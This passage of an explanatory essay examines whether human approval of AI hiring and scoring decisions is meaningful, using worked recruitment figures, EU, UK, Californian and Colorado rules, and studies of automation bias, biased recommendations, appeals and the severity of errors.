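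At a single stage of recruitment, then, a person can decide who advances while the rejections are automatic. The running example shows how large this effect could be with the manager who reads the greens and glances at the reds. Suppose Group A is green, Groups B and C are amber and Group D is red. The manager reads each green file for three minutes and does the same for the first 1,500 ambers, which cover all of Group B and a quarter of Group C. She looks at each red file for two seconds and rejects the remaining ambers unread.

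| Files | Number | Time on each | Total hours | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1,000 | 3 minutes | 50 | 900 |
| Amber, read | 1,500 | 3 minutes | 75 | 600 |
| Amber, unread | 1,500 | None | 0 | 300 |
| Red | 6,000 | 2 seconds | 3 | 200 |

She has worked for more than three weeks and can truthfully say the process involved a great deal of human judgement. Yet the system in effect rejected 7,500 people, 500 of them qualified. Averages for the whole process don't show this, so an employer has to ask about human involvement separately for each decision.

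The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, can consult their CVs, and decides whether each person advances. That counts as meaningful involvement even though the tool has already ranked the candidates.

The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-check company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. A vendor's survey is weak evidence of the exact share, but it suggests that the practice extends beyond the employers who volunteered to talk to the ICO.

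Under British law, employers in this position can either meaningfully involve a person in each decision about a candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards the law then requires. The second option means telling candidates about the automated processing and letting them put their side, have a person review the decision and contest the result. The law firm DLA Piper considers the first option a high bar for employers with many applicants and expects many of them to need the second.

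The second option may also be better for the applicant. Someone who knows that a machine rejected her can ask a person to review the decision. If the employer treats the decision as human because a recruiter spent two seconds approving it, she may never learn that she had a right to a review.

### Three minutes or ten seconds

Reading 10,000 files at three minutes each takes 500 hours. One recruiter who reviewed files for six hours a day would need 83 working days, and a team of ten would need just over eight. At ten seconds each, the work takes about 28 hours, and one recruiter can finish it within a week. An employer that gives one recruiter a week to review all the files is therefore allowing only about ten seconds for each, which leads to rubber-stamping even if nobody tells the recruiter to do it.

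The time a reviewer needs for a real approval depends on the question. A person who reads 240 words a minute gets through about 720 words in three minutes, roughly a two-page résumé, but only 40 in ten seconds. Forty words are enough to confirm that a driving licence is still valid or to notice that the applicant uploaded a blank page, so a ten-second check can be real when the criterion is a single fact. Judging whether six years of running a restaurant would prepare someone to manage a hospital ward requires more reading.

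Override records are better evidence of whether a recruiter considers the files than the time she spends on them, since she could have a file open for three minutes without reading it. Suppose the system uses the cut of 0.25 and recommends rejecting all 2,000 people in Group C, 400 of whom are qualified. A recruiter who spotted only one in ten of those 400 would still override 40 recommendations. If she overrides none, her approval adds little, because either she isn't considering the files or she learns nothing from them that the system hadn't already taken into account.

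An employer with fewer than 500 hours can give everyone a superficial review or give some people a proper one. Reviewing only the 3,000 files in Groups B and C would take 150 hours at three minutes each, or 500 hours at ten minutes each. The employer would then have to treat the other 7,000 results as automated decisions, with whatever safeguards the law requires. For a first interview, reviewing only Groups B and C is probably the better use of the recruiters' time, since a glance at each file in Group D would identify very few of its 200 qualified people.

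### What the law counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The article doesn't define "solely".

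The EU's Court of Justice read the article broadly in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When she asked the agency for an explanation, it told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because lenders chose whether to lend. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the refusal counted as the decision, the agency would owe the woman no explanation and the lender would be unable to give one.

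A company that scores job applicants for employers could be in SCHUFA's position. The ruling therefore makes it risky for a developer to assume that a client's recruiter always makes the decision.

In the United Kingdom, Article 22A, which has applied since February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which includes most suitability scores. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making, warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. For example, an employer might point to the manager who chose between five finalists, when the decision that mattered to the other applicants was the earlier one that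 produced the shortlist. The consultation on the draft ran until 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

California's privacy regulator has written the most explicit test of whether a human is really involved in a decision. From 1 January 2027, its rules will cover technology that "replaces or substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, including hiring, according to the legal news service Mondaq. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules set no minimum time for this review.

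Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and education, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every hiring decision. An employer could satisfy both and still make solely automated decisions, for which it would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI part of the EU's simplification package postponed these duties for hiring and education systems until December 2027. *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, from the Society for Computers & Law, dates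 that part of the package to 29 June 2026.

| Rule | When it applies | What it expects of people |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | A decision rests solely on automated processing | The article gives no test, but strong reliance on a score can make the score the decision |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Nobody is meaningfully involved in the decision | Involvement that is more than a token, judged partly by how far the decision depends on profiling |
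| Privacy rules (California) | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Interpreting the output, analysing it with other information, authority to change the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | The system is high-risk | Being able to understand, disregard, reverse and stop it |
| New AI law (Colorado) | Technology makes, guides or assists a consequential decision | An opportunity for human review after an adverse decision |

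Suppose a recruiter spends three minutes on every file and still follows the score in 98% of cases. In Britain and California she would probably count as involved, because she considers each case and can change the result. In the EU, a rejected applicant could argue that the recruiter draws strongly on the score. It is unclear how a court would distinguish heavy reliance from frequent, independent agreement. Colorado's law, also due to take effect on 1 January 2027, would apply either way.

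Colorado's approach has an advantage over the others because it covers tools that merely assist a decision. If a law applies only when no person is involved, an employer can avoid it by adding a nominal approver who just clicks a button, and the applicant loses the law's safeguards. Colorado's broader coverage removes that incentive, but it also reaches many ordinary tools that have little influence on the outcome.

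Article 22 may still change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU digital law, reached the Council in November 2025 (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026). AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critique from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the Commission as moving away from a general ban on solely automated decisions. The proposal would allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make automatic screening of job applicants much easier to justify.

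Member states seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop them. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position mentions no change to the article. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The present Article 22 stays in force until the two institutions agree on a text.

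### When AI writes the criteria

All these tests check for a person at the moment of decision. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) looked at what happens before that. Between September and December 2025, they interviewed 22 people in the United States who use generative AI to recruit staff. Nearly all felt they had the final say over whom to hire. Yet AI systems had often written the job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and summarised the applications and interviews.

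One director of recruitment said his company didn't use AI for any real hiring decisions. He also said that Gemini, Google's AI model, transcribed his team's conversations with hiring managers about a job and helped produce the questions and rubrics, and that the team didn't have to do much beyond that. The team once used an AI-written rubric without checking it, and nobody noticed that the seventh item didn't belong there until it had affected how they ranked the candidates.

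Another participant put AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager, and said it was very uncommon for anyone to go back to the transcript. Suppose a candidate talks for 30 minutes, perhaps 3,900 words, and the summary is 150 words long. If it omits the candidate's best project, the manager can't take that project into account and has no way of knowing it was left out, even if she has full authority, long experience and plenty of time.

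A third recruiter used an AI agent that approved about 15% of candidates, whom she could move to the next stage "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible for the outcome and the agent did only what she told it to do. But a person can be responsible for a decision without having considered it, and she had left that consideration to the agent.

Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring and warn that laws about automated decisions may not cover this kind of influence. The ICO's draft guidance, for example, says that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely to have a significant effect on anyone in most cases. That is sensible for a weekly team meeting, but an interview summary can be all a hiring manager reads about a candidate.

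The interviews can't show that AI changed who got a job, because nobody compared decisions made with and without it. The participants were also an unusual group. Of the 560 people the researchers wrote to on LinkedIn, 19 took part, and the other three participants came through personal contacts and referrals. AI influence can also improve a decision. One participant was reluctant to hire an applicant because someone on her team already knew the person, but she reconsidered after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who also did well on a take-home assessment.

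Recruiters have long judged people by criteria that someone else wrote, such as old job descriptions or a colleague's list of questions. Who wrote the criteria matters less than whether somebody who understands the job has examined them before anyone applies them. Checking a rubric properly might take an hour, and it improves the decision about every candidate, so an employer with time for only one careful review should probably review the rubric.

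### Whether designing the model counts

The ICO says that designing the system isn't enough on its own to count as human involvement in every decision. Specialists may choose what the system measures, recruiters may set the weights, and a board may adopt the cut score, but they do this long before there are any decisions about real people, so their work can't directly influence or alter a particular person's result.

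The employer's argument is strongest for simple rules. If a bus company rejects everyone without a driving licence, the managers who wrote the rule knew whom it would exclude and intended to exclude them. The computer only carries out their wishes. The ICO acknowledges that employers may use algorithms to filter by specific criteria fixed in advance. The designers of a suitability score, by contrast, may choose every weight and still not know who will score 0.2.

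Even with the licence rule, though, nobody considers the applicant who ticked the wrong box. Approval is part of applying a standard, whereas designing a system is a way of setting one. A good design means that a reviewer needs to intervene less often, but it doesn't provide a reviewer for the cases where it fails. The bus company's rule isn't wrong for that reason, but the company should treat the rejections as automated and give applicants a way to correct a mistake.

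### Designing the review step

Employers can do a lot to encourage real approvals through how they set up the software and the recruiters' work. The most direct change is to ask reviewers for a first judgement before they see the score. Surati and colleagues similarly propose that recruiters explain their reasoning before seeing any AI-generated content, partly because some of their participants were losing skills. One junior recruiter worried that she couldn't do her job without ChatGPT. Their interviews didn't test the idea, but Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had tested a version of it in 2021, in an online experiment where 199 people made choices about food. People followed wrong AI advice less often when the design made them think first, for example by answering before they saw the advice, but they liked the most effective designs least.

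Texas applies the same principle on a large scale in its school tests, where human markers don't see the engine's score. But a recruiter who judges every file unaided has to spend the full 500 hours, so the system's recommendations save her no time. An employer could instead hide the score on a random 5% of files. Those 500 files would take 25 hours at three minutes each, and the employer could compare what its recruiters decide alone with what they approve when they can see a recommendation.

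To protect low scorers from being neglected because of their place in the list, the software can show the files in random order, without colours, and reveal the score only after the recruiter has opened the application. The employer can then compare how long recruiters spend on files from each group. A typical time of 170 seconds for green files and 4 seconds for red ones would show the problem that the ICO describes. Giving every file equal attention conflicts with the earlier finding that reviews are most useful near the cut score. A reasonable compromise is to give every application at least enough time to be read, and to use any spare time on the uncertain cases.

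A daily limit on approvals is easy to set but can also be easily evaded. At three minutes a file and six hours a day, a recruiter can approve 120 files, so the system could stop at 120 and hold the rest until the next day. If her manager still expects 500 a day, she will find a way round the limit or the backlog will grow until someone removes it. The software can also require a separate approval for each person. Where that would be pointless, as with hundreds of applicants who all lack a compulsory licence, the employer should record one decision to apply the rule to all of them, rather than hundreds of individual approvals that nobody made.

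Recorded reasons are useful only if they concern the applicant. "Low score" just repeats the recommendation, whereas "has supervised one person, and the job involves supervising 20" shows that someone read the file and gives the applicant something to dispute. The reason must also come from the reviewer. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed told an AI tool what to summarise from a conversation and used the result to fill in the candidate's scorecard. If an employer lets the system draft the reasons, its records will be complete but won't show that anyone thought about those reasons.

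The reviewer also has to be free to depart from the score, and employers can easily undermine that freedom without forbidding overrides. If the software requires a written explanation for an override but accepts an agreement with one click, agreeing is always easier. Asking for a short reason in both cases removes the difference. Fear of blame also discourages overrides. If a recruiter overrides a rejection and the new employee does badly, everyone can see whose decision it was, but nobody finds out when she approves the rejection of someone who would have done well. A manager who examines only the overrides will therefore teach recruiters to stop making them, and should also examine an equal number of agreements.

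Of these settings, only the first judgement has direct experimental support here, and that evidence comes from choices about food rather than job applicants. The Commissioner's findings and the recruiter interviews give good reasons to try random ordering, limits on volume, recorded reasons and even-handed checks on overrides, but neither source tests these measures. An employer with 10,000 applicants could test them itself by randomly assigning recruiters to different versions of the screen and giving each group some files whose correct outcome the employer already knows.

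## Whether human review improves selection

Reading 10,000 applications properly takes about 500 hours, so an employer needs a good reason to do it. The usual case for having a person approve every decision rests on four premises:

1. Automated selections contain errors.
2. A reviewer can see those errors.
3. Reviewers correct more errors than they add.
4. Apart from accuracy, an employer owes each applicant a decision for which someone answers.

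Premises 1 to 3 together make up an argument that review leads to better decisions, and that argument fails if any of them is false. Premise 4 doesn't depend on the other three. Someone who accepts it could want a person to approve each rejection even if that made the decisions slightly less accurate.

### Which errors a reviewer can see

Automated selections contain errors, but people make errors too, and sometimes more of them. In the running example, a cut score of 0.5 produces 1,200 errors even though the scores are perfectly calibrated. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) asked online workers to read eight short biographies and pick the four that belonged to a given occupation. The other four came from a similar occupation, such as professors when the workers were looking for teachers. On average, workers on their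 own classified about 58% of the biographies correctly, and a neural network classified 85% correctly. The experiment took place in 2019, and that network is now outdated.

Reading files one at a time, however carefully, will catch an obvious error such as a blank upload, but it is a poor way to find errors that show up only across many files. Suppose a system recommends 30% of the men and 20% of equally qualified women. A recruiter who opens 20 files, half of them from women, will see about three recommended men and two recommended women, and has no reason to suspect a problem. Across 2,000 files the numbers would be about 300 and 200, and an analyst comparing the totals would easily spot the difference.

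*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people resist a system that favours one race. The results cover 528 people in the United States and 1,526 hiring scenarios. Each scenario showed five résumés for one job. Two belonged to white men, two to equally qualified men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one to someone without the right background. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

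The researchers made up the AI recommendations themselves so they could set the level of bias. A neutral system recommended one qualified man from each group. A severely biased one recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. A moderately biased one favoured a group about as strongly as three real language models had in a separate simulation.

Anyone who picked three of the four qualified men had to take two from one group and one from the other. For high-status jobs, participants took two white men 49.3% of the time without recommendations and 90.4% of the time when a severely biased system favoured white men. When the system favoured the other group, participants took two men from that group 90.7% of the time.

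The 90% is easy to mistake for the share of interviews that went to the favoured group. The results are smaller as pass rates, but still bad.

| Recommendations for high-status jobs | Two chosen from the favoured group | Favoured candidates who passed | Other candidates who passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (white men in place of a favoured group) | 49.3% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 1.01 |
| Moderately biased towards white men | 75.0% | 87.5% | 62.5% | 0.71 |
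| Severely biased towards white men | 90.4% | 95.2% | 54.8% | 0.58 |

Both biased systems led to pass rates that would break the four-fifths rule, even though a person made every decision.

An important weakness of the experiment as a test of oversight is that the four main candidates were equally good. Participants lost nothing by following the recommendation and may have used it to break a tie. They might resist more if it favored a weak candidate over a strong one. Most participants were also not professional recruiters, although hiring experience made no clear difference to the results.

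The strongest evidence against premise 2 is that a bad system still influenced people who noticed it was bad. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates for high-status jobs when a severely biased system favoured the other group. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to help a little, raising the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue in a later commentary, *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, that rules calling for a human in the loop fall short because of this influence on reviewers.

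*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found something similar among professionals. About 1,400 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although participants' own prejudices still affected them. An employer worried about discrimination would therefore do better to fix or replace a discriminatory system than to rely on a human reviewer to catch its bias.

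### Errors corrected and errors added

A reviewer can also overturn decisions that were right. If all errors are equally bad, review therefore improves accuracy only when

share of wrong recommendations corrected × number of wrong ones > share of right recommendations overturned × number of right ones

Suppose a system is right in 85 cases out of 100, and a reviewer overturns 5% of its correct recommendations. She adds 4.25 errors, so she has to correct more than 28% of the system's 15 errors to improve overall accuracy. If a better system is right in 95 cases, the same reviewer adds 4.75 errors and has to correct more than 95% of the system's five. Review therefore gets harder to justify on accuracy as systems improve, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same.

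Peng and colleagues' results allow estimates of both sides of this comparison. The researchers gave participants recommendations from the neural network or from a simpler model that worked from the words in each biography, and told them they could disregard the advice. The figures below are averages over the six occupations, per 100 biographies.

| | Neural network | Simpler word model |
|---|---|---|
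| Right when the model decided alone | 85 | 83 |
| Wrong recommendations that people corrected | 6 | 4 |
| Right recommendations that people overturned | 25 | 15 |
| Right after people decided | 66 | 72 |

People scored only 58 on their own and did better with advice from either model. But in all six occupations, people with a model's advice did worse than the same model alone. An employer should therefore have used people only if it wasn't ready to use the model alone, and should then have given them the model's advice.

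Participants accepted about 62% of the neural network's wrong recommendations and 76% of the simpler model's. Peng and colleagues suggest that people trusted the simpler model more because they found it easier to understand. That trust raised their overall accuracy, because the model was usually right, but it also made them worse at catching its mistakes. They also picked up the simpler model's biases. When choosing surgeons, they identified male surgeons 16 percentage points more often than female ones, the same gap the model had on its own. The gap was three points when participants used the neural network.

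Psychologists had found that formulas beat people long before anyone used AI in hiring. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled studies in which experts and formulas combined the same information about candidates. The formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, and the experts' had a correlation of 0.28. (A correlation of 0 would mean that the predictions were useless, and 1 that they were perfect.)

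The correlation improves by more than 50%, but the effect on who gets hired is smaller. If half of all applicants pass, and both the predictions and later performance follow a normal distribution, about 64 of every 100 people who pass under the formula will be in the better-performing half of applicants, compared with 59 under the experts. Five extra good hires in 100 are worth having when the formula takes only some arithmetic, though the experts also did better than chance. The most likely reason they did worse than the formula is inconsistency. An expert may hold a lukewarm reference against one candidate and overlook it in the next, whereas a formula gives it the same weight every time.

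The meta-analysis compared experts with formulas, but a reviewer is closer to an expert who can see a formula's answer and depart from it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined that situation using records from 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more of these exceptions ended up with employees who left sooner. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions because they knew something the test had missed.

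Managers were not randomly assigned to make exceptions, so some of those who made them may have had other problems that made staff leave. They may also have accepted shorter stays in return for better workers. The researchers checked for this second possibility where they had data on output, and found no sign of it.

Reviewers can also put in less effort and rely on a system's output instead of checking for themselves, a tendency called *automation bias*. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters 44 résumés each, with help from AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better system put in less effort and judged the résumés less accurately than those with the worse one. Kaya and Bogers (2026) report in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that experienced recruiters gained from the lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the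 AI was good. An employer that buys a better system therefore can't assume that its reviewers will keep checking as they did before.

The broadest summary, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Combining the two tended to help where people alone did better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI did better.

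The pooled experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. If today's systems are better than recruiters at predicting who will do a job well, this pattern suggests that adding a reviewer will usually reduce accuracy somewhat. But it is far from certain that they are better, and this is hard to test because most employers never find out how the people they rejected would have done, whereas sorting biographies by occupation has a right answer. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, examined 40 representative works on AI recruitment and found none establishing that a system could safely make final employment decisions.

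### Where people and AI did well together

The most favourable evidence about reviewers comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, its recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people who might be suitable. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The CVs in the search results don't show names, photos or gender.

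Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. For each way of working, they divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women who had a CV online by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

| How candidates were found | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top candidates, if the portal had contacted them automatically | 0.699 |
| Recruiters skipped the AI's list and searched | 0.813 |
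| Recruiters looked at the list, then searched | 0.854 |
| Of these, candidates from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Of these, candidates from the recruiters' own searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters who used the list chose a more balanced set of candidates from it than the AI's own ranking would have given. The set they then found on their own was even more balanced. By contrast, Wilson and colleagues' participants passed on the AI's bias almost unchanged.

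But the recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, partly based on the job's industry and how difficult it looked. The two sets of vacancies may therefore differ, and Kaya and Bogers' figures suggest they do. The AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 on vacancies where recruiters used the list and 0.699 on all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. The AI drew up its lists before the recruiters acted, so this gap of about 0.03 must come from the vacancies or the CVs available at the time. The gap between recruiters who used the list and those who skipped it is only 0.041. (The paper's text gives 0.063, but the averages in its table differ by 0.041.) Most of the apparent benefit of combining people with AI could come from which vacancies recruiters chose to use the list for.

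The improvement from 0.710 to 0.791 is harder to attribute to other causes, because it compares the AI's list with recruiters' choices from that list for the same vacancies. It also fits a pattern in which balance rose with the attention recruiters gave candidates. Among recruiters who skipped the AI's list, the ratio was 0.687 for the CVs they only saw and 0.813 for the people they contacted.

None of this shows that the recruiters chose better candidates. Jobindex doesn't know who got hired. The ratio also compares women and men in the whole database, not those qualified for a particular job, so a fair search for an electrician could score well below 1. The only hint about quality is the share of people contacted who replied that they were interested. This was about 15%, and it was reassuringly no lower for vacancies with more balanced lists.

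Two randomised studies found that recruiters chose better candidates when AI gave them more information. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with a recruitment platform that uses AI to interview applicants. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs had completed a 30 to 40 minute AI interview. Some recruiters saw each candidate's résumé and a score based on it, while others also saw a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiter had chosen whom then interviewed everyone on the shortlists. Of the candidates chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it.

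The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could plausibly be from 1 to 34 points. A second experiment, with 34,493 applicants, found a difference of 20 points, but the true effect could plausibly be zero. Two members of the research team work for the platform. The outcome was another interview, not performance at work. The jobs were junior technical ones, where Aka and colleagues expect the benefit to be largest.

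In a much larger trial, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Human recruiters assessed every interview and a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. The paper's latest version, revised in September 2026, reports that applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. More of them also started work and stayed, and they were no less productive. The AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more information relevant to hiring.

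In these trials, AI gathered the evidence and people judged it, whereas usually AI recommends and a person approves. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Because people made the choice in every group, neither trial shows whether the people were needed. A system that shortlisted candidates directly from the interview reports might have done better or worse than Aka and colleagues' recruiters.

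### Why the results differ

The best explanation for the mixed results is that human review helps when the reviewer has information the system lacks. Peng and colleagues' participants read the same biographies as the models, so they could improve on a recommendation only by weighing the same evidence better, which people are rarely good at. By contrast, Jobindex's recruiters could search the database themselves, and the recruiters with AI interview reports had evidence that wasn't in the résumés.

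The value of new information depends on the applicant's score. Suppose a recruiter phones a referee, and qualified applicants are four times as likely as unqualified ones to get a glowing reference. For someone in Group B, such a reference raises the probability of being qualified from 50% to 80%. For someone in Group D, it raises the probability from about 3% to 12%, still below the cut of 0.25 that the employer's error costs justified. A reviewer with good independent information can therefore change many decisions near the cut score but very few far from it.

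The information also has to be good. Hiring managers usually meet the candidates, so those who overrode the job test probably had impressions that the test didn't capture, yet they still made worse hires. A friendly chat can make a manager more confident without making her more accurate. The AI interviews that helped recruiters, by contrast, asked every candidate about the same job-related skills.

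Feedback probably matters too. Jobindex's recruiters can see how many of the people they contact reply with interest, so they find out fairly soon whether they are choosing sensibly. Participants in the experiments got no such feedback. Ordinary recruiters get feedback only about the people they let through, so they can learn that they are too lenient but not that they are too strict.

The case for having reviewers judge before they see the AI's recommendation is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Reviewers can't follow advice they haven't seen, and the earlier experiment with food choices supports having them judge first. But Jobindex's recruiters saw the AI's list before they searched and still produced the most balanced results. It may be enough for reviewers to do some of the work themselves, whether before or after they see the recommendation.

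These comparisons are between studies that differ in many other ways, and none of the studies varied these conditions one at a time. A large employer could do so by taking 600 people at random from Groups B and C and having each person assessed separately by the system alone, by a recruiter who sees the score first, and by another recruiter who judges before seeing it. The employer would then interview all 600 properly, regardless of the decisions, and count how often each method had been right. A difference of more than about five percentage points would be hard to put down to chance. Until employers run tests like this, premise 3 is a reasonable hope in some settings and probably false in others, so it isn't a good enough basis for requiring approval everywhere.

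### What an employer owes the people it rejects

Even if the evidence had shown that a system working alone made fewer errors than any reviewer, a qualified woman in Group C could still object to her rejection. The employer could truthfully tell her that four in five people with her score aren't qualified, but that is a fact about other people, and nobody considered whether it applied to her.

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns calls the ideal behind this objection individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits. A recruiter who considers an applicant's file can notice that she changed jobs because two employers went bankrupt, and can decide that the generalisation "people who change jobs a lot don't stay" doesn't fit. The recruiter can also give a reason, hear a reply and reconsider. But recruiters generalise too, and one who rejects her because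 of that generalisation is doing what the system does, with less data.

A separate argument for human review is that a rejection can do real harm, so somebody should have to justify it. An AI system can't lose its job, apologise or feel ashamed. Requiring a recruiter to approve the decision makes a named person responsible for it.

Requiring human approval may put responsibility on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on someone who had little control over it. A recruiter who approves a biased system's recommendations is in that position. The experiments suggest that she will probably pass on the bias, and may do so even if she thinks poorly of the system. Her managers should answer for the result, if anyone should, because they chose the system, the cut score and how many files she has to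 read in a day.

So an opponent of mandatory approval can accept premise 4 and still say that the institution should answer for the decision. The employer would take public responsibility for the system, explain its decisions, compensate people it wronged, and let rejected applicants appeal to a person who can reverse the result. This is a strong reply, and the evidence on accuracy makes it stronger. Applicants who appeal can tell the reviewer what the system missed, such as the two bankruptcies. That gives reviewers the independent information they seem to need, whereas in routine approval they often get the same file the system has already scored.

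A serious disadvantage of appeals is that they help only the applicants who make them. With a cut of 0.5, the employer rejects 600 qualified applicants. If 30 of them (5%) appeal and all succeed, 570 are still rejected. Those who appeal are unlikely to be typical, because appealing takes time, confidence and some idea of what went wrong. Human approval of every decision covers all applicants without their having to ask, provided the reviewer actually considers each file.

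Senior leaders' responsibility for a selection system also doesn't replace attention to the individual. Ofqual's chair answered to MPs for the A-level grading model, but the students had lacked someone to check their own grades. An employer that apologises for its system every year but never reopens a case has taken responsibility for a policy without helping the woman in Group C.

It is hard to say how much applicants care about having a person involved. In Jabarian and Henkel's trial, nearly four in five of those offered a choice picked the AI interviewer, perhaps because it was more convenient. In Aka and colleagues' experiments, about three quarters of the people invited to an AI interview never completed it, though its length may have put many of them off. Neither figure measures how applicants feel about who makes the final decision. A survey wouldn't settle the question either, because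 an applicant can be happy to talk to an AI interviewer and still expect a person to explain a rejection.

For most rejections, an easy appeal process and an employer that is accountable for its system can meet the demands of responsibility and respect at least as well as having a person routinely approve decisions. They can't do so when the appeal is heard too late to prevent the harm. A student who wins an appeal in November has still missed the start of the course, and an applicant who wins after the employer has filled every place may get only an apology. In those cases, a person has to consider the decision before it takes effect, or the school or employer has to hold a place open until the appeal is over.

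## How use and severity should limit autonomy

How much a deployer should let a scoring system do alone depends on its use, and in particular on how severe the consequences of an error would be. The same system could serve both university admissions and practice quizzes. In admissions, an appeal can come too late to save an applicant's place, which is hardly a concern with a practice quiz.

### The parts of severity

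For the person concerned, severity has three parts. One is the *size of the loss*, measured against what would have happened otherwise. A qualified applicant who wrongly fails a résumé screen loses a chance at the job rather than the job itself, because she might not have got it anyway.

Another part is *reversibility*, meaning whether anyone can undo the decision and how hard that would be. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), a paper on AI agents in public agencies and other regulated settings, treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. It separates changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft or a pending record, from those that are hard to undo, such as a final submission. An employer can change a pending rejection in seconds. Once it has sent the rejection and given the job to someone else, a correction may mean creating a second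 job. A recruiter's approval may make a mistaken rejection less likely, but the mistake is just as hard to undo as if the system had sent the rejection alone.

The third part is whether the person gets *another chance*. An American nursing candidate who fails the licensing exam can retake it after a wait, usually 45 days. The retake doesn't reverse the first result, but it makes failing less damaging.

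An institution that sets autonomy for a whole procedure should consider more than the effect on each individual. It should also consider how many people one mistake can affect, whether a wrong decision harms third parties (such as the patients of an incompetent nurse who passes), and whether errors come to light. If a system dismisses an employee for missing a shift, she can produce the rota that shows she worked it. A rejected applicant usually has no comparable evidence, and the employer never sees how well she would have done. Hidden errors do more harm than is apparent because nobody corrects their cause.

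| Decision | Loss to the person | Reversible? | Another chance | People one mistake can affect | Harm to others | Do errors come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice test | An evening | Yes | At once | A class | None | Usually, if students see the answers |
| First résumé screen | A chance of a job | Until the employer fills the places | Other employers | Thousands | Little, since interviews follow | Wrong rejections hardly ever |
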